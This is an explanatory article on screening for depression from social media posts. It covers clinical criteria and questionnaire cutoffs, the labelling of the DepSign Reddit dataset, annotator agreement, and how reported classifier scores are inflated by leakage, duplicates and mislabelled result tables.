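# Automated depression screening from social media posts: accuracy, label noise and the harms of wrong results

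## What is depression screening from social media posts?

Depression screening from social media posts uses software to identify posts or users that show signs of depression. The software is a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled by people and then assigns one of the same labels to new text. Many classifiers use only two labels, depressed and not depressed, while others grade severity. DepSign, a widely used collection of Reddit posts, has three labels: not depressed, moderately depressed and severely depressed.

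Clinicians used these words long before programmers did, and they attach conditions to them that a short text rarely settles.

### What clinicians mean by depression

The usual point of reference is the *major depressive episode*, which the American Psychiatric Association defines in its diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR. UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024) reproduces the criteria. A person must have at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and the symptoms must be a change from how that person was before. The nine are:

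- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowness that other people can see
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

At least one of the five symptoms must be depressed mood or loss of interest. Most of the symptoms must also occur nearly every day, so two bad nights in two weeks don't count as insomnia.

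The five symptoms must also cause significant distress or impair the person's social life, work or other important activities, and neither a substance nor another medical condition may be the cause. For a diagnosis of major depressive disorder, a psychotic disorder must also not explain the episode better, and the person must never have had a manic or hypomanic episode, which would suggest bipolar disorder instead. Bereavement and financial ruin can cause intense sadness, poor sleep and weight loss without any disorder, so in these cases the clinician has to judge from the person's history and from how people in their culture express distress.

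A diagnosis requires a clinician's judgement. *Use of the Manual* (2022), a chapter of the Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR, warns that checking off symptoms is not enough to make one. It also allows a clinician to diagnose someone who falls just short of the full criteria, if the symptoms are persistent and severe. To judge impairment, a clinician will often need to hear from family members as well as the patient.

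Two patients with the same diagnosis may also not share a single symptom, as Shani and Stade (2025) point out in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*. This is possible even though a diagnosis requires five of the nine items on the list, because several items have two opposite forms. One patient might have low mood, lost appetite, insomnia, agitation and fatigue. Another might have lost all interest in things, eat too much, oversleep, move slowly and feel worthless. There is no particular reason to expect those two people to write alike.

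### How severity is graded

According to *Introducing a depression-like syndrome for translational neuropsychiatry*, DSM-5 grades depression as mild, moderate or severe by the number and intensity of the symptoms and how far they impair the person. The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, is similar. In BMJ Best Practice's summary, mild depression involves no intense symptom and some impairment, moderate depression involves several marked symptoms and considerable impairment, and in severe depression the person can hardly function at all.

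These grades divide what NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, describes as a continuum of severity. Its current depression guideline merged four older categories into two, "less severe" and "more severe". Shani and Stade go further and recommend that computer scientists use scales instead of categories where they can, partly because people often move back and forth across the diagnostic threshold from week to week, so their category depends on the day of the assessment.

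### Screening and the two questionnaires

Screening tests people who have not sought a diagnosis, to find those who should have a proper assessment. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, describe the standard procedure, in which a questionnaire with a cutoff fixed in advance sorts people into positive and negative, and a clinician then assesses the positives. The official task force in the United States recommends screening for depression, but its counterparts in Canada and the United Kingdom do not.

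That study used the PHQ-9, the most common depression questionnaire in general practice. It has nine items, one for each DSM symptom, and respondents rate from 0 to 3 how often each has bothered them in the past two weeks. Totals run from 0 to 27. *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* gives the usual bands as mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20. The BDI-II, the second edition of Beck's Depression Inventory, has 21 items, also scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 63. *Enhancing benefit finding and psychological well-being in depression care* gives its bands as 0–13 for minimal or no depression, 14–19 for mild, 20–28 for moderate and 29–63 for severe.

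The same depression score can be given different severity names. A PHQ-9 score of 15 is moderately severe on the usual bands. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* (Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German trial that counted scores of 15 and above as severe. NICE puts its dividing line at 16, so under its guideline a person who scores 15 has *less severe* depression. A word like "severe" is therefore already ambiguous before anyone uses it to label a social media post.

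Researchers judge the PHQ-9 against a reference standard, meaning the best available assessment of whether someone has the condition. For depression this is a structured diagnostic interview, preferably a semi-structured one, in which a trained clinician follows a set plan but uses clinical judgement. Negeri and colleagues pooled the individual records of 44,503 people from 100 studies. In the 47 studies with semi-structured interviews, a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 had a sensitivity (which computer scientists call recall) of 0.85, meaning that it flagged 85% of the people whom the interview found depressed. Its specificity was also 0.85, meaning that it left 85% of the other people unflagged and wrongly flagged 15%. Specificity was a little higher, at 0.89, among people with no current diagnosis or treatment, the group that screening programmes are meant for.

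Raising the cutoff score reduces false positives but misses more cases. With a cutoff of 5 points, the PHQ-9 identified 98% of cases but correctly ruled out only 53% of non-cases. With a cutoff of 15, it identified 52% of cases and ruled out 96% of non-cases.

Changing the reference standard matters about as much. The PHQ-9's sensitivity at the same cutoff of 10 dropped from 0.85 to 0.64 when it was compared with fully structured interviews, which need no clinical training to administer. Negeri and colleagues attribute the drop to the interviews, which produce a substantial number of false diagnoses that then count as cases the PHQ-9 missed. A classifier's accuracy is likewise hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers took as the truth.

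### From questionnaires to posts

A questionnaire can only screen people who fill it in. In *Detecting and Measuring Depression on Social Media Using a Machine Learning Approach*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) give the usual reasons for screening posts instead: interviews are expensive, many people with early symptoms never see a professional, and social media already hold a time-stamped record of what people feel and do.

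In one of the earliest studies in their review, De Choudhury and colleagues (2013) trained a classifier on data from 476 Twitter users, 171 of them depressed. The data covered how much the users posted, whom they interacted with, and the emotion and style of their language. Using all of these features, the classifier labeled 71.2% of the users correctly. This was promising but less impressive than it sounds, because labeling everyone as not depressed would have been correct for 64% of them.

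Because assessing people one by one is slow, researchers soon turned to proxy labels, which are stand-ins for a diagnosis, such as membership of a depression forum or the statement "I was diagnosed with depression". These labels made much larger datasets possible. For a 2017 Twitter dataset, Shen and colleagues used such statements to label 1,402 users as depressed, and treated more than 300 million other accounts as not depressed. Nobody can verify the statements, and users who don't make them may be depressed too, but proxy labelling became the most common method in the field.

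Researchers then began to compare systems through *shared tasks*, competitions in which organisers give every team the same labelled data and score all entries in the same way. The CLPsych workshop ran one on depression and post-traumatic stress disorder on Twitter in 2015. From 2017 the eRisk lab released data for a series of tasks on the early detection of depression, in which systems processed people's Reddit posts in chronological order. It later added tasks on severity, in which systems had to fill in Beck's questionnaire from a person's posts. DepSign, the dataset for a 2022 shared task at the LT-EDI workshop, introduced the three-level severity labels. In *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media*, Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 310 papers from 2019 to 2024 and found that most relied on data from one of these three sources.

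The same survey shows that researchers rarely use a clinical instrument to make the labels. Of 59 new datasets, 20 relied on people disclosing a diagnosis, and 18 relied on annotators who read the material and chose a label. These annotators might be mental health experts, graduate students or laypeople. Only six datasets used self-report questionnaires, and one of those drew on diagnoses in medical records. Bucur and colleagues attribute this to recruitment difficulties, since questionnaires give more reliable labels but few people agree to take part.

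*AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) uses "diagnosis" for any model that classifies a person's current state rather than forecasting a future one. A doctor would not call most of this diagnosis, so the term can hide the difference between screening and diagnosis.

### Judging a post and judging a person

A post-level system classifies a single post, while a user-level system classifies a person from their posting history. Labels from self-disclosure are normally user-level because the statement is about the author. Annotators mostly label single posts, as they did for DepSign.

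The difference between assessing a single post and a posting history matters because a depressive episode is something a person has for at least two weeks. A single post might describe one bad evening in an otherwise ordinary month, while a posting history can at least show whether low mood keeps coming back.

Post-level output can still lead to decisions about people if someone adds a rule such as "flag any author with one severe post". Each post then adds another chance of a false flag. Suppose a classifier has a specificity of 0.90 per post, and a person who is not depressed writes 20 posts. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Errors are probably not independent, because a writing style that causes one error will tend to cause more, but frequent posters still run a higher risk than people who seldom post.

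### How to read the measures

All the common measures are calculated from one kind of table. In this example of 100 invented posts, the rows show the reference label and the columns show the classifier's output.

| Reference label | Output: not | Output: moderate | Output: severe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not depressed | 72 | 7 | 1 | 80 |
| Moderate | 6 | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| Severe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
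| Total | 79 | 17 | 4 | 100 |

**Accuracy** is the share of posts on the diagonal (72 + 8 + 2), or 82%. A program that labelled every post "not depressed" would reach 80% without detecting any depression. Accuracy therefore misleads when one class dominates, and this happens in real studies. Tsugawa and colleagues (2015), also in the review by Liu and colleagues, reported 66% accuracy on 209 Japanese Twitter users, of whom 128 were not depressed. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would have scored 61%. Recall was 0.37, so the classifier found roughly 30 of the 81 depressed users.

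**Sensitivity and specificity** require a yes-or-no classification, so we count moderate and severe together as depressed. The classifier flags 13 of the 20 depressed posts (sensitivity 65%) and leaves 72 of the other 80 unflagged (specificity 90%). The remaining eight are false alarms.

**Predictive values** are the proportions of flagged and unflagged posts that the test classifies correctly. Of 21 flagged posts, 13 are cases, so the positive predictive value is 62%. Of 79 unflagged posts, 72 are non-cases, so the negative predictive value is 91%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, predictive values depend on how common depression is. For the PHQ-9 at a cutoff of 10, Negeri and colleagues calculated a positive predictive value of 65% when 25% of people are depressed and 23% when 5% are.

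**Macro-F1**, the usual score in competitions with several labels, is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. For each label, precision is the share of posts given that label that truly have it, recall is the share of posts truly having that label that the classifier finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "moderate", precision is 8/17 and recall is 8/15, so F1 is 0.50. F1 is 0.91 for "not depressed" and 0.44 for "severe", which makes macro-F1 0.62. The five severe posts count as much in this average as the 80 posts in the largest class. The program that always outputs "not depressed" gets 0.30.

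**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement beyond what chance alone would produce. With these row and column totals, random labelling would agree on about 66% of posts. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or 0.47, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers also calculate kappa between two human annotators who label the same posts, to gauge label noise (errors and inconsistencies in the labels themselves). None of the other figures here account for label noise, because each is calculated as if the reference labels were correct.

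**Quadratic weighted kappa** suits ordered labels because it weights each error by the square of the number of steps between the two labels. Calling a severe post moderate counts as 1, and calling it not depressed counts as 4. The errors in the table add up to 24, compared with 55.5 for random labelling with the same label totals, so the score is 1 − 24/55.5, or 0.57. This is higher than the plain kappa because most errors are only one step off.

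The measure that matters depends on who uses the output. Someone who checks their own posts gets one result, and a negative or too mild one may falsely reassure them that nothing is wrong. In the table, seven depressed posts were classified as "not depressed" and two severe ones as "moderate". A platform deciding whom to show a helpline number, or a clinician deciding whom to call, works from the flags, so they can use positive predictive value to estimate how much of that effort goes to the wrong people. A researcher estimating how common depression is in a population can tolerate far more error, provided the mistakes cancel out. They nearly do in the table, where 20 posts are depressed and the classifier flags 21, although eight of those flags are wrong.

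## How were posts labelled not, moderately or severely depressed?

Two people labelled the posts in DepSign, reading each one and choosing a label using a short list of written rules. Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi, computer scientists at SSN College of Engineering in Chennai, describe the procedure in *Data Set Creation and Empirical Analysis for Detecting Signs of Depression* (2022). Only five of the 59 datasets that Bucur and colleagues list have severity labels for posts.

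### Collecting the posts

Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi downloaded archived posts from five Reddit forums: r/MentalHealth, r/depression, r/loneliness, r/stress and r/anxiety. They stored each post's title, text, date and forum. They deleted emoticons before the labelling began, which can remove a clue to the writer's tone.

All five forums are about mental health or distress, so a "not depressed" post in DepSign is usually one that somebody wrote in a forum for people who are struggling, rather than an ordinary post about football or cooking. For the same reason, the share of depressed posts in DepSign doesn't measure how common depression is on Reddit.

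Two "domain experts" then labelled the posts. The paper doesn't give either one's profession, training or clinical experience, so a reader can't tell whether they had ever assessed a patient. Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi acknowledge that the guidelines were difficult to write because the annotators had to judge a person's mental health from a single post.

### The written rules

| Label | What the post contains |
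| --- | --- |
| Not depressed | Only one or two lines on an irrelevant topic; momentary feelings about a present situation; a question about medication; or a request for help with a friend's difficulties |
| Moderately depressed | Changing feelings (low for some time, then better for some time); signs that the author doesn't feel completely immersed in any situation; hope for life |
| Severely depressed | More than one disorder, or a history of suicide attempts |

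A post needs only one item from the list to be labelled "not depressed" or "severely depressed", but the guidelines are unclear about whether "moderately depressed" requires one item or all three. The medication rule covers "asking questions about any or medication", which is apparently missing a word, and an annotator could take it to mean questions of any kind.

The rules overlap, and the paper gives no order of priority. A post by someone who survived a suicide attempt five years ago and now writes hopefully about the future fits both "moderate" and "severe". If they also ask whether to change their antidepressant, the post fits all three labels. Other posts arguably fit none, such as one by someone who has felt low every day for a month and sees no hope, but has only one disorder and has never attempted suicide.

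There is also no label for mild depression, even though the paper's introduction divides depression into mild, moderate and severe. The annotators had to label posts by mildly depressed people as either not depressed or moderately depressed.

### How the rules differ from clinical severity

DepSign's rules don't involve counting symptoms or judging their intensity, as clinicians' grades do, and none mentions work, relationships or self-care. They describe duration only vaguely, as "momentary" feelings or feeling low "for some time", whereas a diagnosis requires symptoms lasting at least two weeks.

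The gap between label and actual severity is widest for "severe". A second disorder doesn't show how severe the depression is, since a person with mild depression and a phobia of flying has two disorders. A suicide attempt is always serious, but DepSign's rule has no time limit, and an attempt at 17 doesn't mean someone is severely depressed at 40.

There is some precedent for using both criteria. *Mental Disorders in Megacities*, which reports on a mental health survey in São Paulo, classified people as severe cases if they had a disorder and had attempted suicide in the past 12 months. People with more than one disorder also counted as severe, but only if they reported high impairment, with scores of at least 7 or 8 out of 10 in at least three of four areas (housework, work, intimate relationships and social life). The survey graded mental illness as a whole, so even this stricter rule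 doesn't measure the severity of depression.

Hope is an odd item in a list of signs of moderate depression. Presumably it is there to separate moderate cases from severe ones, but most people who aren't depressed also have hope. Changing feelings are ambiguous too, and a clinician who heard about them might want to rule out bipolar disorder.

A question about medication could come from a worried relative, but it could equally come from someone who takes antidepressants. Unlike DepSign, *CNSocialDepress* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) treats mentions of medication, doctors and diagnoses as a primary sign of depression. Its annotators labelled passages in the posts of 233 users of Weibo, a Chinese platform, and marked 555 passages with such mentions among 116 depressed users and only two among 117 others. The difference is partly due to how the researchers selected the depressed users, all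 of whom had disclosed a diagnosis. Still, it suggests that DepSign's medication rule could put quite a few depressed people in the wrong class.

The rules are easier to defend as a guide to what a post expresses. A post that only asks about dosage doesn't express depression, even if its author is depressed. But readers can easily mistake a label like "severely depressed" for a fact about the author.

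### The rules applied to the published examples

Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi print one example for each label, and all three are hard to square with the rules.

The person whose post was labelled "not depressed" has spent six years of major holidays alone, mostly because of a retail job. They moved to a new state nine months ago, and their friends there have just let them down at New Year. They suspect their depression makes them boring, describe a constant weight of loneliness, say they are starting to lose all hope, and ask for tips on making friends. The six years of holidays alone and the reference to their own depression count against the label, though perhaps the annotators saw a passing holiday mood or a request for advice.

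The writer of the "moderately depressed" post wonders whether it would matter if they disappeared. They feel too tired to go on or to end it. They have asked friends for help without getting any, and believe nothing they do will make a difference. The post mentions no hope or better spells, so the only rule left to support the "moderate" label is the vague one about not feeling immersed. A clinician would want to ask this person about suicide straight away.

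The author labelled "severely depressed" is 22 and afraid of a relapse. She last took antidepressants four years ago, and at 19 she drank heavily and used cannabis for two months before things improved. Lately she has felt a bit low, makes mistakes, struggles to remember things and wants to sleep most of the time. She is on a week's holiday, and the thought of going back to work makes her feel sick. These symptoms deserve an assessment, but she mentions no suicide attempt. The annotators may have counted the drinking and cannabis use as a second disorder, although her ups and downs seem to fit "moderate" better. Going by the texts alone, I expect most readers would worry more about the second author than about her.

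The same two researchers and their colleagues later ran the first competition on the data. *Findings of the Shared Task on Detecting Signs of Depression* (Sampath, Thenmozhi and colleagues, 2022) shows three shorter samples. In the one labelled "severe", the writer can't express how bad they feel right now and wants to fall asleep forever. The post mentions neither a second disorder nor a past attempt, and "right now" suggests the momentary feelings that count as "not depressed". The annotators presumably took the wish to sleep forever as a wish to die, which is a sensible reading but isn't in the rules.

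The six posts suggest that the annotators relied partly on their overall impression of how distressed the author was, but six posts are too few to show how often the labels depart from the guidelines across the dataset.

### What the agreement figures mean

The annotators labelled 20,088 posts, and Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi kept only those on which both had chosen the same label. Their table gives 16,632 kept posts and their text gives 16,613. The class counts add up to the larger number, which the competition also used:

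| Label | Training | Development | Test | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not depressed | 1,971 | 1,830 | 848 | 4,649 | 28% |
| Moderate | 6,019 | 2,306 | 2,169 | 10,494 | 63% |
| Severe | 901 | 360 | 228 | 1,489 | 9% |
| Total | 8,891 | 4,496 | 3,245 | 16,632 | 100% |

These counts include some duplicates. The mix of labels also varies between the three parts, with "moderate" making up 68% of the training posts but 51% of the development posts, which teams use to tune their systems. Macro-F1 weights the classes equally, so performance on the "severe" label counts for a third of every test score, though only 228 test posts have that label.

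Keeping 16,632 of 20,088 posts means that the annotators agreed on 82.8% of them. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.686. Together, the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.45:

(0.828 − 0.452) / (1 − 0.452) = 0.686

Chance agreement is this high because "moderate" is so common. As a rough check, two people who assigned labels at random in the proportions shown in the table would agree 48% of the time. The annotators' agreement was therefore about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect. This is "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale, and Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi take it as proof that the annotators applied the guidelines consistently.

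But consistency doesn't make the labels valid. Suppose the guidelines had told annotators to label every post of more than 200 words "severely depressed" and every other post "not depressed". Two careful annotators would have reached a kappa close to 1, but the labels would have measured only length. Similarly, two annotators can easily agree that a post mentions a past suicide attempt, whether or not its writer is depressed now. Testing validity would require a separate assessment of the people who wrote the posts, such as a diagnostic interview, and DepSign doesn't have one.

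The kappas that clinicians achieve depend heavily on the design of the study. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* reports a test-retest kappa of only 0.28 for major depressive disorder in the DSM-5 field trials. A test-retest study repeats the assessment, and the patient may feel different or give different answers the second time. Agreement is easier when both raters judge the same evidence. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a second rater watched recordings of a tenth of the diagnostic interviews, and kappa was 0.84. DepSign's annotators also judged the same evidence, since both read the same text, so their kappa of 0.686 is more fairly compared with 0.84 than with 0.28.

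### What happened to the disputed posts

The annotators disagreed on 3,456 posts, or about 17%, and these were removed. The paper doesn't report which labels the annotators disagreed over, but the removed posts were probably mostly borderline.

Research on offensive tweets supports this guess. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes a dataset for which researchers had studied why annotators disagreed. Carelessness explained less than 1% of the disagreements, while about 15% came from missing information, 20% from ambiguous wording and over 65% from differences in subjective judgement. I see no reason why depression would be easier than offensiveness to judge from a short text.

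A screening tool would have to classify these borderline posts in use, and they tend to be the hardest to get right. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), also about offensive language, found that performance dropped sharply on posts the annotators disagreed on. Even the best choice of training data gave an F1 of only 0.574 on them. The paper warns that systems can score highly simply because a benchmark has too few difficult examples.

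For DepSign, we can calculate an upper limit on a classifier's agreement with the annotators. On a disputed post, it can match at most one of the two. Even if it reproduced all 16,632 agreed labels, its average agreement with the two annotators would be no more than 91% across the original 20,088 posts. Filtering out disputed posts also doesn't remove those that both annotators misjudged in the same way, as they may have done with the lonely retail worker.

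### Other ways to label posts

Like DepSign, DepSeverity is a dataset of Reddit posts with questionable severity labels. It sorts posts into minimum, mild, moderate and severe, like the bands of the BDI-II. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, 2026) traced the posts to an older dataset about stress and found that none of the ten source forums was about depression.

Many newer datasets record symptoms instead of severity. For *ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025), a licensed psychologist read 1,484 Reddit posts and marked the sentences that showed or contradicted any of the nine DSM symptoms, with a short reason each time. Another clinician can check a label like this against the sentence, which is much harder with the label "severe" alone. The psychologist found no DSM symptom in 392 of the posts, although earlier annotators had flagged them using the broader BDI-II list. Because one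 person made all the final decisions, we don't know how far a second psychologist would have agreed.

The posts in ReDSM5 show 1.39 symptoms on average, far fewer than the five that a diagnosis requires. In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) had licensed clinicians highlight the relevant words in 1,017 posts and assign them to 12 categories. The posts averaged 2.4 categories, also below five, even though three of the categories, including hopelessness, aren't separate DSM symptoms. The posts in the two collections also differ greatly, with suicidal thoughts in 11% of ReDSM5's and suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 56.5% of Bolegave and Bhattacharya's.

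Neither dataset has severity labels, and adding up the symptoms wouldn't be a good substitute. People writing a post don't go through a list of nine symptoms, so they may well have some they don't mention. Chen tested this with large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, which marked each symptom in a post as present, absent or unclear. Fewer than 1% of their judgements were "absent", so nearly every symptom not marked as present was marked as unclear. Chen then counted a post as severe if it showed at least five symptoms. With this rule, the two strongest models missed 42 of the 50 "severe" posts in a sample from DepSign. A cutoff of seven caught none. Chen concluded that such cutoffs suit a clinical interview, where the clinician asks about every symptom.

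*MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset, uses a separate code, "not mentioned", for missing information. The researchers recruited 21 annotators through social media to label posts for 38 symptoms and 12 kinds of life event. The researchers calculated kappa only where both annotators thought the post mentioned the symptom or event. This excludes disagreements about whether it was mentioned at all, so the kappas are probably too high.

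Even a careful symptom label isn't a diagnosis. *Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (2026), which uses the ReDSM5 annotations, explains that these only match a sentence to a symptom and don't cover duration, severity or impairment.

Clinicians can judge more from a posting history than from a single post. For *ReDepress* (2025), three clinical psychologists read between 3 and 37 posts by each of 204 users, looking for signs of remission followed by relapse. The 22-year-old in DepSign's "severe" example was worried about relapse, but a single post can't show whether someone is relapsing. Agreement was still a problem. For one of the post-level labels, attention bias, Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.39 for full agreement but 0.97 for majority agreement. Xu and colleagues reported no agreement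 score for CNSocialDepress because their annotators settled disagreements by discussion and kept revising the guidelines.

The other option is to ask the people who wrote the posts. In the eRisk severity tasks, the label is a user's own set of answers to the BDI-II, which covers every symptom, whether or not the user posted about it. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (2026) gives the eRisk severity bands as 0–9 for minimal, 10–18 for mild, 19–29 for moderate and 30–63 for severe depression. The usual BDI-II bands are slightly different, so a score of 29 counts as severe depression on the usual scale but moderate in eRisk.

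The main drawback is the small number of users. Bucur and colleagues list 20 for the 2019 eRisk data, 90 for 2020 and 170 for 2021. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, a 2026 paper, has 3,953 PHQ-9 scores, but they come from people who were talking to an AI mental health service, not posting in public. Most were already seeking help, and 59% scored 15 or more, while only 3% scored below 5. A model trained on this group would have very few examples of people without symptoms, who make up most of the population in real screening.

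Clinical labels are easier to find outside social media. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 datasets of interviews, medical records, essays and other texts. Many take their labels from DSM or ICD diagnoses, questionnaires, or rating scales filled in by clinicians. Many are much smaller than DepSign, with a few hundred entries or fewer, and only a minority are openly available.

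## How accurate are the classifiers on these labels?

The winning system in the 2022 DepSign competition chose the same label as the annotators for 65.8% of the test posts. A program that always answered "moderate" would have matched 66.8%, but the winning system was much better at telling the three labels apart. The organisers ranked teams by macro-F1 to reward that ability, and the winning system scored 0.583. Other published F1 scores for DepSign range from below 0.2 to 0.877, and much of that variation comes from how researchers ran their tests.

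### How the winning system chose a label

*OPI@LT-EDI-ACL2022* (Poświata and Perełkiewicz, 2022) describes the winning system, which averages the outputs of two language models. Both began as RoBERTa-large, a neural network that learned general English by filling in hidden words in a large collection of text. The network splits a post into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into a list of numbers that represents the whole post.

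Poświata and Perełkiewicz added a final layer that converts this list into three scores, one for each label. They then *fine-tuned* the network on labelled posts. After every batch of 16 posts, an algorithm adjusted the network slightly to make the annotators' labels more probable, going through the training posts ten times in all. This training doesn't use the annotators' written rules. The network picks up whatever wording tends to go with each label, including any that reflects annotators' habits that the rules don't mention.

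Poświata and Perełkiewicz trained the second model, DepRoBERTa, on an additional 396,968 Reddit posts before fine-tuning it. These posts were mostly about depression, anxiety and suicide, and were meant to adapt the model to how people write about these subjects.

To combine the models, the system first turns each model's three scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of a label = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all three labels)

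It then averages the two probabilities for each label and picks the label with the highest average. Suppose one model assigns a post probabilities of 0.20 for "not depressed", 0.45 for "moderate" and 0.35 for "severe", and the other assigns 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55. The averages are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45, so the system labels the post "severe", although the first model alone would have labeled it "moderate".

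Each model accepts at most 300 tokens, and the longest post in DepSign has 5,065 words. If someone mentions a suicide attempt near the end of a long post, the model may not process that sentence.

### The 2022 scores

Poświata and Perełkiewicz set aside 1,000 labelled posts for development. The organisers scored the final systems on 3,245 other posts, whose labels the teams didn't have. The last row of the table is calculated from the label counts.

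| System | Development accuracy | Development macro-F1 | Test accuracy | Test macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.664 | 0.605 | 0.614 | 0.552 |
| DepRoBERTa | 0.661 | 0.616 | 0.626 | 0.571 |
| Average of the two | 0.695 | 0.637 | 0.658 | 0.583 |
| Always "moderate" | 0.510 | 0.225 | 0.668 | 0.267 |

A program that labels every post moderate would be more accurate than the winner, because two-thirds of the test posts are moderate. But the winner does far better on the other two labels, since that program would find none of those posts. Averaged over the three labels, the winner found 59% of the posts with each label, compared with 33% for the program.

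Only two of the 31 teams had an accuracy above 0.668, according to the organisers' results table. Both scored 0.671, meaning they classified about eight more posts correctly than they would have by always answering "moderate". One of them came eighth on macro-F1 with 0.536 and the other came 29th with 0.372, so accuracy is a poor guide to how useful these systems are.

The teams in second to twelfth place all had similar macro-F1 scores, between 0.524 and 0.552, although they used quite different methods, including symptom-related word features, added datasets and voting among several models. Sampath and colleagues counted 25 teams that used pre-trained models like RoBERTa.

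Poświata and Perełkiewicz could analyse errors only on their development posts. Their system's most common error was labelling a moderate post "severe", and it also often confused "moderate" with "not depressed". Both errors are off by one level, which matters less for a rough ranking than when a "severe" label triggers a phone call.

RoBERTa-large was best at recognising posts that weren't depressed, DepRoBERTa was best on severe posts, and their average was best on moderate ones. Averaging raised the overall score, but the averaged system was worse than DepRoBERTa at finding severe posts. Someone building a tool to find people at high risk might reasonably prefer DepRoBERTa, even though its overall score came second.

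### Why the dataset paper reports 0.877

Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi reported an accuracy and an F1 of 0.877 in the paper that introduced DepSign. They used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on numerical summaries of the words in each post. This method is much simpler than fine-tuning RoBERTa, so it would be surprising if it really beat all 31 teams by such a margin.

The two scores come from different tests. Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. They also balanced the labels with SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples by, for instance, taking the numbers that represent two similar severe posts and generating new numbers between them.

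Without SMOTE, their best F1 was 0.647. The combination that later reached 0.877 had scored only 0.456.

SMOTE is legitimate if researchers apply it only to the nine training parts. If they apply it to all the data first, the test part will contain artificial posts blended from training posts, which the model will classify easily. This is a form of *leakage*, where information about the test examples reaches the model during training. Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi don't say which they did, but they list the balancing step before classification and cross-validation.

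Their results are also strong circumstantial evidence of leakage, though only the original code could settle the question. With SMOTE, the accuracy of this combination rose from 0.695 to 0.877. Balancing only the training posts usually makes a model choose the largest class less often, which tends to lower accuracy when most test posts belong to that class. A gain of 18 points is much easier to explain if the test parts also contained artificial posts. Accuracy and F1 also became almost equal for most of the better models, as they would if the test parts had similar numbers of each label.

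Duplicates are a separate problem. Poświata and Perełkiewicz found that only 2,720 of the 8,891 training posts were unique:

| Label | Training posts | Unique posts | Average copies of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not depressed | 1,971 | 916 | 2.2 |
| Moderate | 6,019 | 1,401 | 4.3 |
| Severe | 901 | 403 | 2.2 |
| Total | 8,891 | 2,720 | 3.3 |

Kayalvizhi and Thenmozhi don't describe removing the duplicates before cross-validation. If they kept the duplicates and assigned posts to the ten parts at random, each other copy of a test post had a 90% chance of being in the training data. A model can do well on test posts by memorising their copies, so duplicates may have inflated even the 0.647, which came from cross-validation without SMOTE.

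The paper describes its F1 as a weighted average, in which bigger classes count for more, but some of the numbers only make sense as macro-F1. One linear model has an accuracy of 0.623 and an F1 of 0.273. A model that always predicted "moderate" would have a macro-F1 of about 0.26 and a weighted F1 of nearly 0.5, so 0.273 is far too low to be the weighted F1 of a model with that accuracy.

Poświata and Perełkiewicz removed the duplicates before training. They also found posts that were in both the training and development sets, and their counts imply there were 195. They then moved most of the development posts into the training set, which gave them 6,006 different posts to train on.

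*Sentiment Informed Sentence BERT-Ensemble Algorithm for Depression Detection* (Ogunleye, Sharma and Shobayo, 2024) also compares scores from different tests. It reports an accuracy of 0.74 and an F1 of 0.69 on Poświata and Perełkiewicz's 1,000 development posts, for a system that adds a score for positive and negative words. The 2022 winner reached 0.695 and 0.637 on the same posts, so the improvement is smaller than a comparison with the official 0.658 and 0.583 suggests. It's unclear how the F1 was averaged. The paper describes its averages as weighted but reports a recall of 0.68, and a weighted recall always equals the accuracy.

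### Correcting the 2023 results

The organisers ran a second competition on DepSign in 2023. *Overview of the shared task on Detecting Signs of Depression* (Sampath, Thenmozhi and colleagues, 2023) gives the winner's macro-F1 as 0.584, almost the same as the year before. The winners' own paper, *DeepLearningBrasil@LT-EDI-2023* (Garcia, Gomes and colleagues, 2023), reports 0.470.

The lower figure is correct, because the organisers' results table has the wrong column headings. Here is the winner's row, with the headings that fit the numbers:

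| Printed heading | Value | Correct heading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.565 | Accuracy |
| Weighted F1 | 0.470 | Macro-F1 |
| Weighted recall | 0.473 | Macro recall |
| Weighted precision | 0.588 | Macro precision |
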